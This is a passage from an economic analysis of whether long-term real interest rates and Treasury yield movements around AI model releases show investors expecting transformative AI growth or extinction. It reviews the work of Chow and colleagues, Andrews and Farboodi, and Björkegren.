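| 0.53 | 1.1 points | 15 points |
| 0.99 | 2.0 points | 29 points |

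Even the lowest slope implies a very large increase in interest rates in the AI case. An extra two points of growth would be much harder to detect, because long-term rates often move by a point or more for other reasons. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in an interview that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates, but that growth above 10% would certainly raise them a lot.

The data can't show whether the relationship between expected growth and real interest rates stays linear at growth rates higher than those observed. Rates could rise much less than the table suggests if people expected much of the growth to consist of new kinds of goods, or expected to lose their jobs. The historical slopes reflect growth that mostly involved neither new kinds of goods nor expected job losses.

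Differences between countries may understate how far interest rates would rise in response to a global boom. When one country's growth prospects improve, its people can borrow from abroad, which limits the rise in its own interest rate. If AI accelerated growth everywhere, the world as a whole could not limit the rise in this way.

### Life expectancy and saving

Chow and colleagues have no comparable regressions for extinction risk. Instead, they review research on whether people save less when they expect to die sooner, which is how extinction risk raises interest rates in the household model.

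Two of the studies took place in Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used differences in when and where a new AIDS treatment became available. The treatment greatly increased life expectancy, and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. However, healthier people can also work more and may spend less on care, so they might have saved more even without expecting to live longer.

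Ciancio and co-authors (2020) avoided this problem with an experiment that changed people's beliefs without changing their health. Many Malawians underestimated how long they would live, and those who received accurate information invested more in farming and livestock.

People with the gene for Huntington's disease have a life expectancy of around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that those who learned early that they carried it were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were more pessimistic about their survival saved less, after accounting for differences in attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

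Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) came closest to studying a nationwide change. They looked at Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and found that each extra year of life expectancy increased years of education by 3%.

Several of these studies measure education, which is an imperfect guide to saving. A student who expects to die young may leave college and put the tuition money into a house for the family, so total saving need not fall. But education is still a useful comparison for extinction, because a degree loses its value when its owner dies. Houses and bonds normally pass to someone else, but after extinction they would be worthless too.

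Parents who want to leave an inheritance would keep saving after a terminal diagnosis, but not if they expected their children to die too. Studies of individual mortality risk could therefore understate how much people would cut their saving if they feared extinction.

They could also overstate it. A person with a medical diagnosis has specific information from a trusted source, while someone worried about AI has to choose among conflicting forecasts. And even if worried people save less, interest rates will rise only if enough of them do so to affect the whole economy.

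### Fear of nuclear war

The Cold War is a closer parallel, since millions of people feared they would die at the same time. Russett and Slemrod (1993) surveyed 431 Americans in 1990 about their saving and their expectations of nuclear war. The paper's title, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, matches what the theory predicts. Chow and colleagues report the opposite, that those who saw a higher risk saved more, but they appear to have reversed the result.

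Other studies compared US private saving during the Cold War with opinion polls on the risk of war and with the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. Chow and colleagues describe these correlations as positive too, and may have made the same mistake, because more minutes to midnight means a lower risk. Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that saving tended to be lower where people considered nuclear war more likely.

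This is weak evidence even with the signs corrected. A country's saving depends on its pensions, taxes and age structure, which can easily produce a correlation across only 19 countries. The studies also don't test whether interest rates rose with the fear of war. Chow and colleagues point out that a nuclear war need not kill everyone, and some people might save more to get through its aftermath.

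Prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 are also hard to interpret. Finer (2021) found that shares in US companies fell further if the company's headquarters was more exposed to missiles in Cuba. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) studied daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear weapons being used. That may be right, or investors may have feared a nuclear war but seen no point in selling, since cash would be worth no more than shares after a full-scale war.

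### Whether people facing doom would borrow and spend

Some critics of the extinction argument doubt that people would spend much more even if they expected the world to end. They argue that how much anyone saved makes no difference if humanity dies, so people should plan for the case in which it survives. Someone who borrows heavily and then lives has to repay the debt.

That reasoning leaves out what people could enjoy before the catastrophe. Someone who expects the world to end in ten years could use an extra million dollars to retire early or travel, while someone who expects it to end tomorrow has little time to benefit. The household model counts the years before the catastrophe in full, and counts later years only if people survive to see them.

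But the benefit from adjusting spending to a risk of extinction can be very small. Consider a household with log utility and no impatience that earns no interest and has enough money to spend 60,000 dollars a year for 40 years. If it learns of a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct in ten years, its best response is to spend about 64,900 a year for the first ten years and 58,400 a year after that if it survives. This raises its expected well-being only as much as 0.1% more consumption would, or about 65 dollars a year. At a 50% risk, the best plan is to spend 96,000 a year for the first ten years and 48,000 a year after that, and the benefit is equivalent to 5.6% more consumption.

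Many households would not reorganize their finances for 65 dollars a year, especially if they had to pay interest to spend early. If most people ignored a moderate risk of extinction for this reason, interest rates would hardly respond to it.

Professional traders might not make up for this. A trader who correctly expects faster growth can bet on higher interest rates and profit when growth arrives, but one who correctly expects extinction can profit only if other investors become more worried first. The historical evidence therefore supports a response to expected growth better than a response to extinction risk, even though the household model predicts the latter more firmly.

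## What the level of long-term real interest rates implies about AI

Chow and colleagues argued in their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis) that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates. These rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

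Long-term real rates in the United States have since roughly doubled. Investors may now expect more from AI, but governments and companies have also borrowed heavily, and the level of rates does not show how much each has contributed to the rise.

### The case in January 2023

At the end of 2022, ten-year and 30-year US real yields were both 1.6%. The 30-year yield had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. Britain's ten-year real yield was −0.2%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. An investor who bought that bond at issue and holds it to maturity will get back about 30% of the purchasing power they paid.

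To estimate how high rates should have been, Chow and his co-authors put Ajeya Cotra's forecasts into the household model, with log utility and an impatience of 1%. The forecasts give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. Growth is 1.8% until transformative AI arrives. After that, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct. The model's 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI.

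The table shows how much other forecasts add. The middle column follows from the yearly probabilities in each forecast.

| Chance of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise in the model's 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points |
| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points |

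The 20% forecast was the central estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. In every row, the rise is close to the most that the probability allows, because ten or twenty years of 30% growth wipe out nearly all of a 30-year bond's value. For the same reason, whether AI is aligned hardly affects the model's rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance of extinction on arrival goes from zero to 100%.

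Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years, and no great weight to it arriving within 30 to 50. They acknowledged that even without AI, their model's interest rate was 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate. They attributed this gap to the model's simplicity and said that AI's effect on the modeled rate was more informative than the rate's level. But observers can see only the level of the actual rate, and have to guess what it would have been without AI.

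### Real yields since 2023

In FRED's official monthly series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), the 30-year real yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, rose to 2.48% that October, fell to 1.93% in September 2024 and reached 2.73% in May 2026.

Long-term real yields kept rising over the summer. On 20 August 2026, the US Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, calls this the highest for that maturity since October 2001, although the Treasury sold no 30-year TIPS between then and February 2010. The nominal 30-year yield peaked at 5.664% on 5 October and was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If investors still expected inflation of 2.2% to 2.3%, as in August, the real yield in late November was about 3%.

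Ten-year real yields rose later and faster. They went from 2.06% to 2.36% in the year to 13 July 2026 (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026), then reached 2.91% by 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The increase after 13 July took less than five months and made up about two-fifths of the rise since the end of 2022.

Real yields also rose outside the United States. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade.

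In 2023, Chow and his co-authors fitted a straight line to past real yields and the growth that followed. Based on yields at the end of 2022, it predicted growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade in the United States and 0.7% in Britain. They warned against taking these predictions seriously. The same line now predicts US growth of about 4% a year until 2036, which would be a remarkable boom but far below 30%.

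### What analysts credit for the rise

Most analysts treat AI as a secondary cause of the rise in yields. ABN AMRO's *Rising bond yields* attributes the rise to worries about government borrowing and uncertainty over inflation and monetary policy. The bank expects term premiums, the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds instead of a series of short ones, to keep rising. Enna blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran and government and corporate borrowing. Robertson's sources stress heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. A strategist at Barclays also told Robertson that US growth had been strong and that central banks no longer held yields down by buying bonds.

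Others think investors have become more hopeful about productivity. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank made this case to Reuters in August 2026 (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). The Dutch bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The bank attributes about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity and 25% to corporate borrowing.

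That is a small amount. The nominal 30-year yield rose by 1.03 percentage points from its low in February 2026 to its October peak. If ING had this rise in mind, AI accounts for 0.21 points of it and expected productivity for about 0.14. Under log utility, investors would only need to expect growth to be 0.14 points a year faster. That is within the range of official estimates of what AI will add, so a rise of that size does not require anyone to believe in transformative AI.

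Economists at AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026, excluding announcements that coincided with major economic data releases. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose about 3.1 basis points more on announcement days than on other days. Term premiums rose about 2.5 basis points, while expected short-term rates did not change significantly. The economists interpret this as investors wanting compensation for absorbing more long-term debt, and perhaps also raising their estimates of how much investment AI will need.

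Even if all 14 increases had been permanent, they would account for 0.43 points, or a third, of the rise in the ten-year real yield since the end of 2022. Investors often anticipate large deals, so part of the effect may have come before the announcement days. But companies choose when to borrow, and if they prefer days when investors are optimistic, yields might have risen on those days anyway.

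Two falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 gave conflicting evidence on whether AI was raising long-term yields. During the first, on 15 October, the ten-year nominal yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 10, despite two reports of higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the drop in yields to fears that an AI setback would hurt growth. Three weeks later, AI shares fell again on worries about regulation and permits for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats this second fall as a natural experiment. He argues that yields should have dropped if building for AI had been pushing them up, so he blames government deficits instead.

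Neither episode is conclusive. A delay in permits might lower AI companies' profits for a few years without changing what anyone expects of the economy in 2050. A single day's fall in yields can have many causes, even when a newspaper or newsletter names only one.

Monetary policy probably explains much of the earlier increase. The 30-year real yield had already risen by around two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and his co-authors attribute to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The rise in the natural rate up to 2025 remains the puzzle that Christensen and Rudebusch described.

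### Turning a yield into a probability

Suppose that AI accounts for one percentage point of the 30-year real yield. In the household model, a probability *p* of doom or bliss within *T* years can add at most −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to a yield. Rearranging this gives the lowest probability that could produce a given increase:

*p* ≥ 1 − e^(−*T* × increase in the yield)

With *T* = 30 and an increase of 0.01, the lowest probability is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. The table gives the lowest probability for other increases and for a ten-year bond.

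| Part of the yield due to AI | Minimum probability within 10 years, from a ten-year bond | Minimum probability within 30 years, from a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 points | 5% | 14% |
| 1 point | 10% | 26% |
| 1.5 points | 14% | 36% |
| 3 points | 26% | 59% |

These probabilities are minimums because they assume that AI would make the bond's payment worthless. If a growth explosion began shortly before the bond matured and left the payment some value, investors would have to assign the explosion a higher probability for the yield to be the same. The minimums also leave out ordinary growth, which can raise yields just as much without any belief in doom or bliss.

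It is harder to decide how much of the yield to attribute to AI, because that requires knowing what the yield would be if nobody expected anything from AI. Past 30-year real yields vary widely, from 3.465% at the October 2001 auction to an average of −0.44% in November 2021. If today's yield would otherwise be as low as in November 2021, AI accounts for about 3.4 percentage points of it, and the probability of doom or bliss by 2056 is at least 64%. If today's yield would otherwise be 3%, AI has no net effect on it.

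Small changes in yields also correspond to large changes in the implied probability of doom. On 19 August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds, and 30-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points. A 3% chance of doom within 30 years would have raised them by the same amount.

Yields are more informative about short timelines. If investors saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year real yield would be 6.9 points higher than without AI. The yield is 2.91%, so without AI it would have to be about −4%, far below anything in the US record. If the yield without AI would be at least zero, investors could believe in at most a 25% chance of extinction by 2036. For a growth explosion that began after five years, the highest probability they could believe in is about 33%, because the bond would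 keep roughly a quarter of its value. The 2023 conclusion therefore still holds for the shortest timelines, unless AI is also lowering yields in another way, such as by making workers save more.

The argument from real interest rates is weaker for moderate AI forecasts. The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.5 percentage points since January 2023, more than the 1.1 points that the Future Fund's central forecast would add. Investors who ignored AI in 2023 and have since adopted that forecast could have caused much of the rise, but so could investors worried only about the deficit.

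Speaking to the Future of Life Institute in September 2025, Halperin discussed one reason for caution, the gap between AI's strong benchmark results and its limited effects on the economy. When he spoke to the Mercatus Center in March 2026, the 30-year real yield was 2.75%. He acknowledged that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but said it was within historical norms and far below what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI. He thought heavy borrowing by AI companies was probably already pushing rates up. He also considered a boom like that of the late 1990s plausible, and a much greater acceleration quite possible in the long run if AI automated nearly all human labour.

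Halperin's comparison is a convincing reply to people who are confident of explosive growth within a decade. It is weaker against someone who sees a one-in-four chance of such growth over 30 years, because that expectation would add only about one percentage point to a yield that has ranged over nearly four points for other reasons.

### Betting on short timelines

Someone who thinks investors are underestimating AI can short long-term bonds by borrowing and selling them, then buying them back more cheaply if yields rise. The expected profit depends on a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage fall in its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. In 2023, Chow and his co-authors calculated that a three-point rise in yields would cut the value of a fund of inflation-linked Treasuries with a duration of 20 years by 60%. The loss would be closer to 45%, because each further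 rise in yields takes less off the price.

They also estimated how much profit the market as a whole was missing. Private investors held about 17 trillion dollars of Treasuries with an average duration of four years. A three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce their value by 12%, or about 2 trillion dollars. Slightly more than half of that loss would come from bonds maturing in more than ten years, so investors would lose roughly 1 trillion dollars even if only long-term rates rose. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds.

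The bond in the August 2026 auction shows how such a bet works. The Treasury first sold it in February at a real yield of 2.473%, equivalent to a price of about 98, and in August it sold for 88.3. A short seller would have gained about 6% in dollars over those six months, before borrowing fees and any interest earned on the money from the sale. The gain was smaller than the 10% fall in price because inflation had added about 3% to the principal and the short seller also owed the lender of the bond an interest payment.

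A trader who is right about AI can still lose money by betting too early. Between November 2018 and August 2020, the 30-year real yield fell from 1.30% to −0.35%. Anyone who shorted the 20-year-duration fund in 2018 would have lost at least a third of the amount sold short, and might have run out of money before yields recovered. Short sellers also pay to borrow the fund's shares. One investor who looked into the trade in 2023 found that this cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. At 5%, ten years of fees would cancel out the whole gain from a three-percentage-point rise in yields.

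Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Most trades face them, but a bet on transformative AI faces another, because the winnings may be worth little or nothing. Nobody can spend them after extinction, and after ten years of 30% growth an extra dollar is worth only about a fourteenth as much under log utility. The trader therefore needs other investors to change their minds while money is still useful. If they do so only a week or a month before a catastrophe, the trader has too little time to enjoy even an enormous profit or to pay for research that might prevent the catastrophe.

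Chow and his co-authors reply that this objection requires the unusual beliefs that AI will go from harmless to lethal almost overnight and that traders will remain oblivious until then. If AI improves more gradually, some investors will notice in time, yields will rise and early traders can take their profits.

One critic questioned whether this would happen smoothly. In the critic's scenario, perhaps 3% of investors would accept the argument several years before AGI, and the rest would stay sceptical for a long time. The early traders would have to wait for other investors to agree with them before their bet paid off. If they foresaw this, they would not bet, and yields would not begin to rise.

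Borrowing money to spend now avoids the problem because it does not depend on other investors changing their minds. In the essay's example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year can borrow at 0%. They expect to repay 5 dollars on average for a 10-dollar loan, and borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. Chow and his co-authors suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow to fund AI safety work today.

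Few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, though. For most households, the closest equivalent is a larger mortgage. Borrowing is also less of a bargain at a real yield of about 3% than it was at 1.6%. A philanthropist who borrows and turns out to be wrong will have less to give later.

### Whether traders have considered the question

In the comments on the essay, one critic argued that prices can't contain a forecast that no trader has made. Investors study companies' products and revenues in detail, but the critic doubted that trading firms included any probability of transformative AI in their spreadsheets, or that the few individuals who did controlled enough money to affect prices. Others found it hard to believe that so many professionals had ignored such a widely discussed subject, and noted that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read the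 forums where these arguments appear. Another commenter answered that Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised to make decades from now. The bonds would still cover those payments if AI made everyone rich, and the payments would no longer be due if humanity went extinct. These buyers therefore have little reason to sell even if their managers expect transformative AI, so other investors would have to sell for long-term rates to rise.

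Several commenters defended the essay by arguing that if transformative AI were likely soon, traders who ignored it would be giving up enormous profits, and that markets have rarely left such large opportunities open for long. Chow and his co-authors add examples of share prices that seemed to reflect information the public didn't have. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices appeared to reflect which contractor was responsible before investigators had identified it. After US hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs contained lithium.

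In both cases, however, the event had already happened and some people knew the truth. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. The early weeks of Covid-19 may be a better comparison, because investors had to forecast something unfamiliar from public information. US shares began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020. Critics of the essay point out that on 26 January a post on the Effective Altruism Forum had urged people to worry, and that some of its readers were stocking up by 6 February. Defenders reply that most forecasters still expected containment then, and that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases.

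Either way, investors were at most a few weeks late. A similar delay would make almost no difference to 30-year yields if AI takes decades to transform the economy, but it could matter a great deal if that takes only months.

Chow and his co-authors would like to see markets that measure these expectations more directly, such as trading in bonds whose payments rise with GDP. Under log utility, the price of such a bond, like that of a share, would not change if investors expected faster growth but would fall if they thought extinction had become more likely. If ordinary inflation-linked bonds fell in price and GDP-linked bonds did not, investors would probably be expecting faster growth. If both fell by the same proportion, investors would more likely be worried about survival.

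## How bond yields move around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall in the weeks around major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They study releases because each has a specific date and gives investors information about how quickly AI is improving. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, yields should rise if a release makes explosive growth or human extinction look closer.

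The falls in bond yields are economically large, but whether the releases caused them is less certain. Several theories could explain the falls without assuming that investors expect slower growth.

### The release dates

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The dates run from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Sixteen of them are in 2025.

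For each date, they track the yields on zero-coupon Treasuries with maturities of one to 30 years and on TIPS with maturities of two to 20 years. To capture leaks, they start measuring 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) before the release and stop the same number of days after it.

On average across the 30 dates, nominal yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by about 1% and that of a 30-year one by about 3%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article about an earlier version of the paper, mistakenly reports that bond prices fell. Andrews says in the article that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and he calls the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

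### Overlapping windows

The 2025 releases were so close together that their windows overlap. Each window spans 61 trading days, with 30 on either side of the release, so sixteen windows add up to almost four times the trading days in the year. A simple average across the windows would count the same change in yields once for each window that contains it.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with this using a regression, following a method from the economist Daniel Björkegren. For example, 20 May 2024 came five trading days after OpenAI released GPT-4o and three after xAI released Grok 1.5, so they model that day's change in yields as the sum of a "five days after" effect, a "three days after" effect and unrelated noise. They estimate the daily effects that best fit the whole period, then add them up from the start of the window to the end to get the total effect of a release.

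The correction for overlap works fully only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. Grok 1.5 would have to move yields as much as GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge the problem but consider an imperfect correction better than ignoring the overlap.

### Placebo dates and shifted yields

Yields often move by 10 basis points over a few weeks, so the result means little without a comparison. Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test, in which they rerun the regression 5,000 times with randomly chosen trading days as placebo release dates, matching the number of real release dates in each calendar year. If releases don't affect yields and their dates are effectively random within each year, the real result should look like a typical placebo result. The p-value measures how unusual the real result is compared with the placebo results.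 If 2% of the placebo results show a larger fall than the real one, the p-value is 0.04, because Andrews and Farboodi double the share to account for unusually large rises as well as falls.

However, companies may not choose their release dates independently. One company's release can prompt a rival to hurry, which makes real releases cluster more than random dates do. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the release dates fixed and sliding the entire history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the real pattern of releases is matched with yields from the wrong dates. The test relies on daily yield changes behaving in much the same way throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi leave out the eight latest dates.

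Testing many bonds makes it more likely that one will show a large effect by chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore calculate a corrected p-value for all the bonds together, by comparing the most extreme real result with the most extreme result from each set of placebo dates or each shift. The table gives these corrected p-values for all releases and for two groups of releases, which they separate using forecasts of AI progress. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

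| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| The 17 around which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| The 13 around which they expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only the permutation test with the shorter window gives a significant result. Andrews and Farboodi explain that doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a single p-value for both. This is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, so the evidence for an average effect is suggestive at best. Longer windows include more unrelated news, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

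### Faster and slower progress

Andrews and Farboodi judge whether a release was good or bad news about AI progress using a Metaculus question about when a company or laboratory will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, one system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and score well on several tests of knowledge. More than 1,900 people have made forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi classify a release as faster progress than expected if the median forecast date moved earlier between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it, and as slower if the date moved later.

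Yields fell mainly around the 17 faster releases. For this group, doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time-shift test. Yields did not change significantly at any maturity around the 13 slower releases.

Andrews and Farboodi also rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would mean an identical order. The corrected p-value for all bonds is 0.003, but it rises to 0.441 with 30-day windows.

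The 0.003 probably overstates the strength of the evidence. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, so the two releases have almost the same changes in yields and forecasts, but the test counts them as separate observations. Several other pairs of releases came within three days of each other.

Yields did not rise around the slower releases, although they should have if faster progress lowers them and slower progress does the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 points around the faster ones. Investors may have been disappointed about one kind of AI but become more confident about AI in general.

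There is little evidence for this. By autumn 2023, forecasters already put the probability of human-level AI by 2040 above 95%, so later releases could hardly raise it. Nearly all the difference between the two averages comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 slower releases came out in those years. Forecasts on the 2040 question are therefore almost no evidence of how investors saw the other 11 slower releases.

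### What the falls imply about investors' beliefs

If investors thought doom or bliss had become less likely, yields would fall. To test whether this change in beliefs could explain the falls on its own, Andrews and Farboodi divide the price of a nominal Treasury by the price of a TIPS bond. The change would not affect this ratio, because the two bonds mature on the same date.

Suppose a ten-year nominal bond yields 4.5% and a ten-year TIPS bond yields 2%. A promise of $1 in ten years then costs $0.644, a promise of $1 adjusted for inflation costs $0.820, and the ratio of the first price to the second is 0.785. If doom becomes less likely and both yields fall by 10 basis points, both prices rise by about 1% and the ratio stays the same. But if the nominal yield falls by 15 basis points and the TIPS yield by only 5, the ratio rises to 0.792. In that case, investors must have changed their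 minds about something that matters in worlds where money is still useful, such as inflation.

The ratio rose around AI releases for longer-maturity bonds. The increase is marginally significant at nine years and more significant beyond that. Within the model, a lower probability of doom or bliss could therefore explain at most part of the increase. The simplest explanation is that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

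The test is limited because the ratio also changes if TIPS become harder to sell relative to other Treasuries. Expected inflation, measured by the gap between nominal and TIPS yields, also fell at all maturities around the slower releases, but only at longer maturities around the faster ones. The higher ratio therefore comes partly from releases around which yields barely changed.

Andrews and Farboodi convert the falls into beliefs using the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for ten to 20 years ahead. They find that the average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points, compared with ordinary dates. Under the Ramsey rule, this could mean that investors lowered their estimate of the annual probability of doom or bliss by the same amount. With σ = 0.5, they could instead have lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by half as much, or 0.049 points. Smaller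 changes in both would also fit.

Rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from ten to 20 years. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would have lowered the most distant rates most, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part.

Changes of 0.049 or 0.098 points are small individually, but there were 30 releases. At 0.049 points each, they would have reduced expected annual growth by a total of 1.47 percentage points. An investor who expected 2% growth in November 2022 would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025, during a major technology boom.

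The alternative, that the annual probability of doom or bliss fell by 2.93 points, is no easier to believe. The probability must have started at 2.93% or more, which amounts to at least a 26% chance over a decade. A risk that large would have added about three points to distant real interest rates. Long-term real yields were 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without this risk distant rates would have been about −1.4%.

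The sums are also arithmetically questionable. They use simple averages rather than the regression, so they count the same fall several times where windows overlap. Each estimate is relative to ordinary dates, and investors could have raised their expectations between releases. Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible, and they turn to other explanations.

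### Open and closed models

All the companies in the main sample keep the weights of their flagship models secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Meta, DeepSeek and several other companies publish theirs. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also looks at these open models and finds that yields moved in the opposite direction around their release.

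The sample contains 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points for the median closed release and rose by about 10 for the median open one. For all releases together, the change was roughly zero.

The regression estimates for 30-year Treasuries are slightly larger, with yields falling 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rising 11 to 15 around open ones. The fall is clearly significant, but the p-values for the rise are between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some other tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between the two groups is 27 to 30 basis points and is the firmest result. For 30-year TIPS, the difference is only 15 to 18 basis points, so around two-fifths of the difference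 in nominal yields seems to reflect expected inflation.

The implausible totals from adding up yield changes across releases largely disappear if yields respond to open and closed models in opposite ways. Björkegren calculates that the releases in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, but adding the open models brings the total close to zero.

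The movements also become harder to attribute to AI's capabilities. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Björkegren finds that forecasts of general AI shifted by similar amounts around releases of both. Open models tend to be less capable, and many come from China, but neither quality nor nationality explains the difference in yields. The difference may arise because open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and these companies borrow to pay for them. Investors might also expect the profits from open models to spread more widely.

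Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren finds no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that moved the general AI forecast earlier and those that moved it later. For closed models alone, yields seem to have fallen more when the forecast moved earlier, but the estimates are very imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fall around the faster releases, but with weaker statistical significance.

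### Whether the releases caused the falls

In the regression, yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release, which makes a causal explanation harder to defend. Some outsiders do see models early, such as the testing organization METR, which had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But Björkegren notes that betting market odds on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days before the release, although details of the model had been leaking for months. For leaks to explain the early fall in yields, bond traders would have to learn about models well before the people who bet on their release dates.

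Results from shorter windows are some evidence that the releases themselves affect yields. Kung and colleagues studied 17 releases and found that the ten-year nominal yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window, compared with 9.0 in a fifteen-day window, so most of the fall happened close to the release.

PIMCO, a large bond investment company, looks at single-day changes in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*. It tracks the real interest rate that markets expect for the five-year period starting in five years. That rate had risen by about 100 basis points since January 2023, but it had fallen by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 days with significant AI releases. PIMCO does not say how likely this was to happen by chance. If the rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, its changes on 43 random days would typically add up to about 40 basis points, up or down, so a fall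 of 100 would be unusual but not extraordinary.

Other news is a serious concern because many of the releases came close together. Three of the six dates in 2023 fall between 3 November and 6 December. The ten-year Treasury yield dropped by about a percentage point that autumn, largely because investors began to expect interest-rate cuts, and the windows around these three releases cover much of the drop. In the permutation test, random dates rarely cluster in such a period, which makes the real result look more unusual than it is. The time-shift test keeps the clusters, and its p-values are higher.

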